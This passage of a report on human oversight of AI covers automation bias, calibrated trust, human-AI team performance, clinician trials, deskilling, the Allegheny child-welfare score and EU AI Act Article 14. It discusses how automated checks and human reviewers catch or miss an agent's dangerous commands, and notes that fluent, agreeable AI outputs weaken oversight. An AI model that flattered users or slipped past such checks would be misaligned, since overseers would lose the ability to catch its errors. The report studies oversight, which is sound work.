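| Decision design | The agent acts freely within set limits and presents related changes together for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors to see whether she still catches them |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does the underlying work without AI |
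| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks and shares long tasks with colleagues |
| Role design | The person who approves the work does not benefit from approving it |

They acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance.

The evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, but a decline within one session doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. For lasting effects, they rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not something they have observed.

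They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she must authorise. They welcome better displays and logs, but say that these cannot remove the fatigue of a long session. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because users often prefer the fluent and agreeable outputs that weaken oversight.

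Anthropic's results suggest that people should stop doing the parts of oversight they do badly. If an automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, asking the person to approve every command wastes attention she could give to the plan and to actions with serious consequences.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since their own remedies include automated checks and limits within which an agent may act freely. But they would still ask whether someone who no longer sees the individual steps can judge a plan. They say experienced developers already tend to assume an agent will do what its plan describes. The automated check also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

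An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automated check for all his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. But when the agent reviews other teams' code for him, he goes back to reading each review himself.

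## Whether calibrated trust makes decisions safer

Designers and trainers try to calibrate operators' trust because they expect it to lead to better decisions. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. Design and training can bring trust into line with reliability.
2. Trust then governs how much operators rely on the system.
3. When operators doubt an output, they can do better than the system.
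4. Their organisation gives them the time, authority and incentive to act on the doubt.

An invented example shows how much depends on each one. The earlier aid makes 58 errors in 1,000 cases. Its operator doubts 70% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs. She has time to act on 80% of her doubts, and her employer lets 90% of those decisions stand. Her own answer is right in 60% of the cases the aid gets wrong and 80% of those it gets right. Overall, she corrects about 17.5 errors and introduces about 7 new ones.

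| | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Aid alone | 58 |
| Aid and operator | 47 |
| The same, but she always has time to act and nobody blocks her | 43 |
| The same as the second row, but she doubts every error and no correct output | 33 |
| Perfect doubt, time and authority together | 23 |

Even an operator who knew exactly which outputs were wrong would leave more than half of them uncorrected unless she also had more time, more authority or better answers of her own.

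### What design can do for trust

Earlier experiments support the claim that design and training can improve trust, within limits. People learn a simple error pattern if they see the results of their choices, and trainees who experience a missed alarm check more often afterwards. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that training, design and organisational processes can reduce automation bias, although their accident case studies cannot show by how much.

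The main objection is that many displays and warnings make people more cautious about both correct and incorrect outputs. If the operator in the example came to doubt 90% of the errors but also 20% of the correct outputs, about 63 errors would remain, more than if the aid had worked alone. Designers can answer this objection only by giving operators something specific to look for and testing whether operators get better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

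### When trust and behaviour part

Operators may rely on a system they do not trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that some people have to use a system whatever they think of it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students considered instructors and teaching assistants more credible than AI but relied on AI more, largely for social reasons. Greater trust in the instructors would not have removed the social barriers to asking them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites other research in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

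In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers use a risk score when they decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that a worker may trust the score and still decide against it, because it covers only some of what matters. The worker also has to consider what the caller said, any recent investigation and the county's resources.

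According to Benk and Sokol, researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. Much of the research cannot show whether trust affects reliance, or how much, because it uses the same behaviour to measure both.

Researchers who measured trust and behaviour separately have often found that trust affects behaviour. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors accepted three times as many wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. It therefore seems reasonable to expect calibrated trust to make decisions safer when operators have the freedom and time to choose whether to rely on the AI. For other operators, an organisation may do better to change behaviour directly, for instance by requiring a second reader regardless of how much anyone trusts the AI.

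### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. A positive g means people working with AI did better than the alternative.

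| People with AI, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 |
| – when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| – when creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as whichever of the two was better alone. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. The result could also arise because people and the AI have different weak spots, as discussed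 earlier.

Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to the quality of decisions on average. But the experiments varied greatly, and the average includes scores that contained little useful information.

In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of the task in advance. These experiments had better results on average (g = +0.22), but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion.

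The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, but may not have caused them. The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small.

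Operators are also becoming less likely to outperform the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that experts answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% in 2026.

An operator can improve on a system that is more accurate than she is overall. If she is right 65% of the time and the system is right 94% of the time, she can improve the results by overriding it only where its chance of being right is below 65%. Such cases will be few, and she is most likely to find them when she knows something the system does not.

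### Trials with clinicians

In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% scored by doctors with only their usual resources, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial on treatment decisions, with 92 doctors, access to GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 points, and the doctors who used it did about as well as the model alone.

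Wrong advice can undo the benefit. Qazi and colleagues, whose trial of doctors with AI training was discussed earlier, put errors into a language model's advice on half the cases. Doctors who saw this advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw it without the added errors.

Written cases leave out the pressures of a clinic. In 2025, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported a study of 39,849 patient visits. A tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Whether patients reported feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study did not test the AI alone, so it does not show whether clinicians with the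 tool did better than the AI would have by itself.

These models are all far weaker than current ones. A better model gives better advice, but it also raises the standard that the doctor and AI together have to beat.

### Loss of skill

An operator who can improve on the system today may lose that ability by using it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

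The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than loss of skill may explain the drop. The doctors also did 734 examinations with AI in the later period, so their total rose from 795 to 1,382. They may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could have got used to waiting for the AI's marks.

Losing skill may matter less if the AI is always available. In a 2024 analysis of 44 randomised trials, operators found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. But an operator needs her own skill when the AI is unavailable or misses something, and hospitals keep her in charge for these cases. Mitchell and colleagues add that even experts over-rely on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

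Hospitals can limit the loss by having doctors work without AI on some days and tracking their results, but patients examined on those days go without the AI's help.

### Time, authority and blame

Operators may recognise an error and still let it through for lack of time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), University of Michigan professor Ben Green notes that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. If an operator has 480 minutes for 200 cases and spends one minute on each, she has time for 28 further checks of ten minutes. If her employer expects her to handle 300 cases because the AI has made the work faster, she has time for only 18, even if her trust in the AI has not changed.

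*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about workers who get bored and miss an AI's mistakes because it is usually right.

Fear of blame can push operators to agree with the system. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has less to fear from missing what the AI also missed, but she has a reason to recall a patient whenever the AI marks something, even if she is confident the mark is wrong.

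The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County provide some evidence that staff can act on their doubts despite such pressures. After the county introduced the 1-to-20 risk score in 2016, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones in 11,802 cases.

Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest this was good judgement, because more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

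Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool labelled by mistake as mandatory investigations, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a case with the label, but this did not stop them from disagreeing with the tool, and they were more likely to disagree when the label was a mistake.

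De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, so they did not depend on the faulty calculation. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so workers hired afterwards might not do as well.

Management also affects whether clinicians act on alerts. In the Nairobi study, they acted on more of the tool's serious alerts after Penda's managers and senior colleagues began encouraging them to use it.

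### Calibrate the operator, redesign the work or automate

Calibrating the operator's trust makes most sense when errors are fairly common and she has her own source of information, as in Allegheny County. Otherwise, an organisation can arrange the work so that less depends on her judgement of the AI.

One option is to make users record their own answer before they see the AI's. This prevents anchoring, in which people shift their judgment towards the first answer they see. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked them less. But in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less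 likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may matter less when the AI is good. In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic scores were 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when clinicians gave their opinion before seeing the AI's and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Having clinicians answer first is still useful to the employer, who can see what they can do unaided and whether that is changing.

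A second reader helps most if the two readers make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of cancers independently, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same faint cancers, that share could be close to 20%. Showing both readers the same AI marks makes shared mistakes more likely, so one of them should read the images without the marks.

Automatic limits, like the one suggested earlier for Autopilot, do not depend on anyone's attention. A hospital system, for example, can block a dose above a fixed maximum. Such limits work only for dangers that designers can specify in advance.

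Better work design can also make operators more willing and able to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving them a role they find meaningful and enough knowledge to master it. The paper acknowledges that operators with conflicting interests may still do the job badly, even when the work is well designed.

The remaining option is to let the system act alone. If the aid in the example made only 2 errors in 1,000 cases, the same operator would correct about 0.6 of them and introduce about 7, leaving nearly 9 errors instead of 2. Given her skills and habits, her review reduces errors only if the aid is wrong in more than about 2.3% of cases.

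That threshold also applies to parts of a job. The original aid is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones. If the operator reviewed only the 100 unusual cases, about 46 errors would remain in total, slightly fewer than if she reviewed all 1,000. She could also spend much more time on each one.

Some medical systems already work without a specialist's review. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the rest. Its task is narrow, and it rejects poor-quality photographs.

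The case against automation is that a system's measured reliability may not last. A fully automatic version of the Allegheny tool would have acted on every miscalculated score. Organisations that let a system act alone therefore need to check samples of its work and be able to stop it. They also need to weigh how severe errors are, because an operator who introduces seven small mistakes may be worth having if she prevents one death.

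### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The current text of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their outputs, and stop the systems. The design must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias, the Act's term for accepting outputs automatically or too readily.

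When AI identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gives Article 14 the same start dates as the documentation rules described earlier, the first of which is in December 2027. It also confirms that a provider that has put a model of AI system on the market by the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the design.

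*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the emphasis on awareness. Providers might treat the awareness requirement as a duty to include a notice, and the experiments on missed alarms suggest that a warning alone does little. The requirement also falls on providers, although deployers control several causes of automation bias, such as workload and the working environment. Deployers have a separate duty to choose competent overseers. Enforcement will also be difficult, because one wrong decision cannot prove that the person was biased, and many decisions have no known right answer.

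Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 should require measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that technical standards should refer to current research on it. They also warn that such measures could make overseers reject too many correct outputs. Most of the standards are unfinished, so they can still be written to refer to this research.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

Green (2021) objects to the whole approach. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. The policies also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. The blame may then fall on a front-line worker who had little control over the system.

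He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works, as it partly did in Allegheny County. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four requirements: the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control her own actions and intend to do the job properly. An agency can test for these conditions before it relies on an overseer. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and does not rule out finding it.

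A review before adoption also cannot catch faults that appear later. The Allegheny scores went wrong while the tool was in use, and workers corrected many of them case by case, apparently without realising that the errors had a common cause. The county might have found the fault sooner if it had tracked how often workers disagreed with the score, and in which cases.
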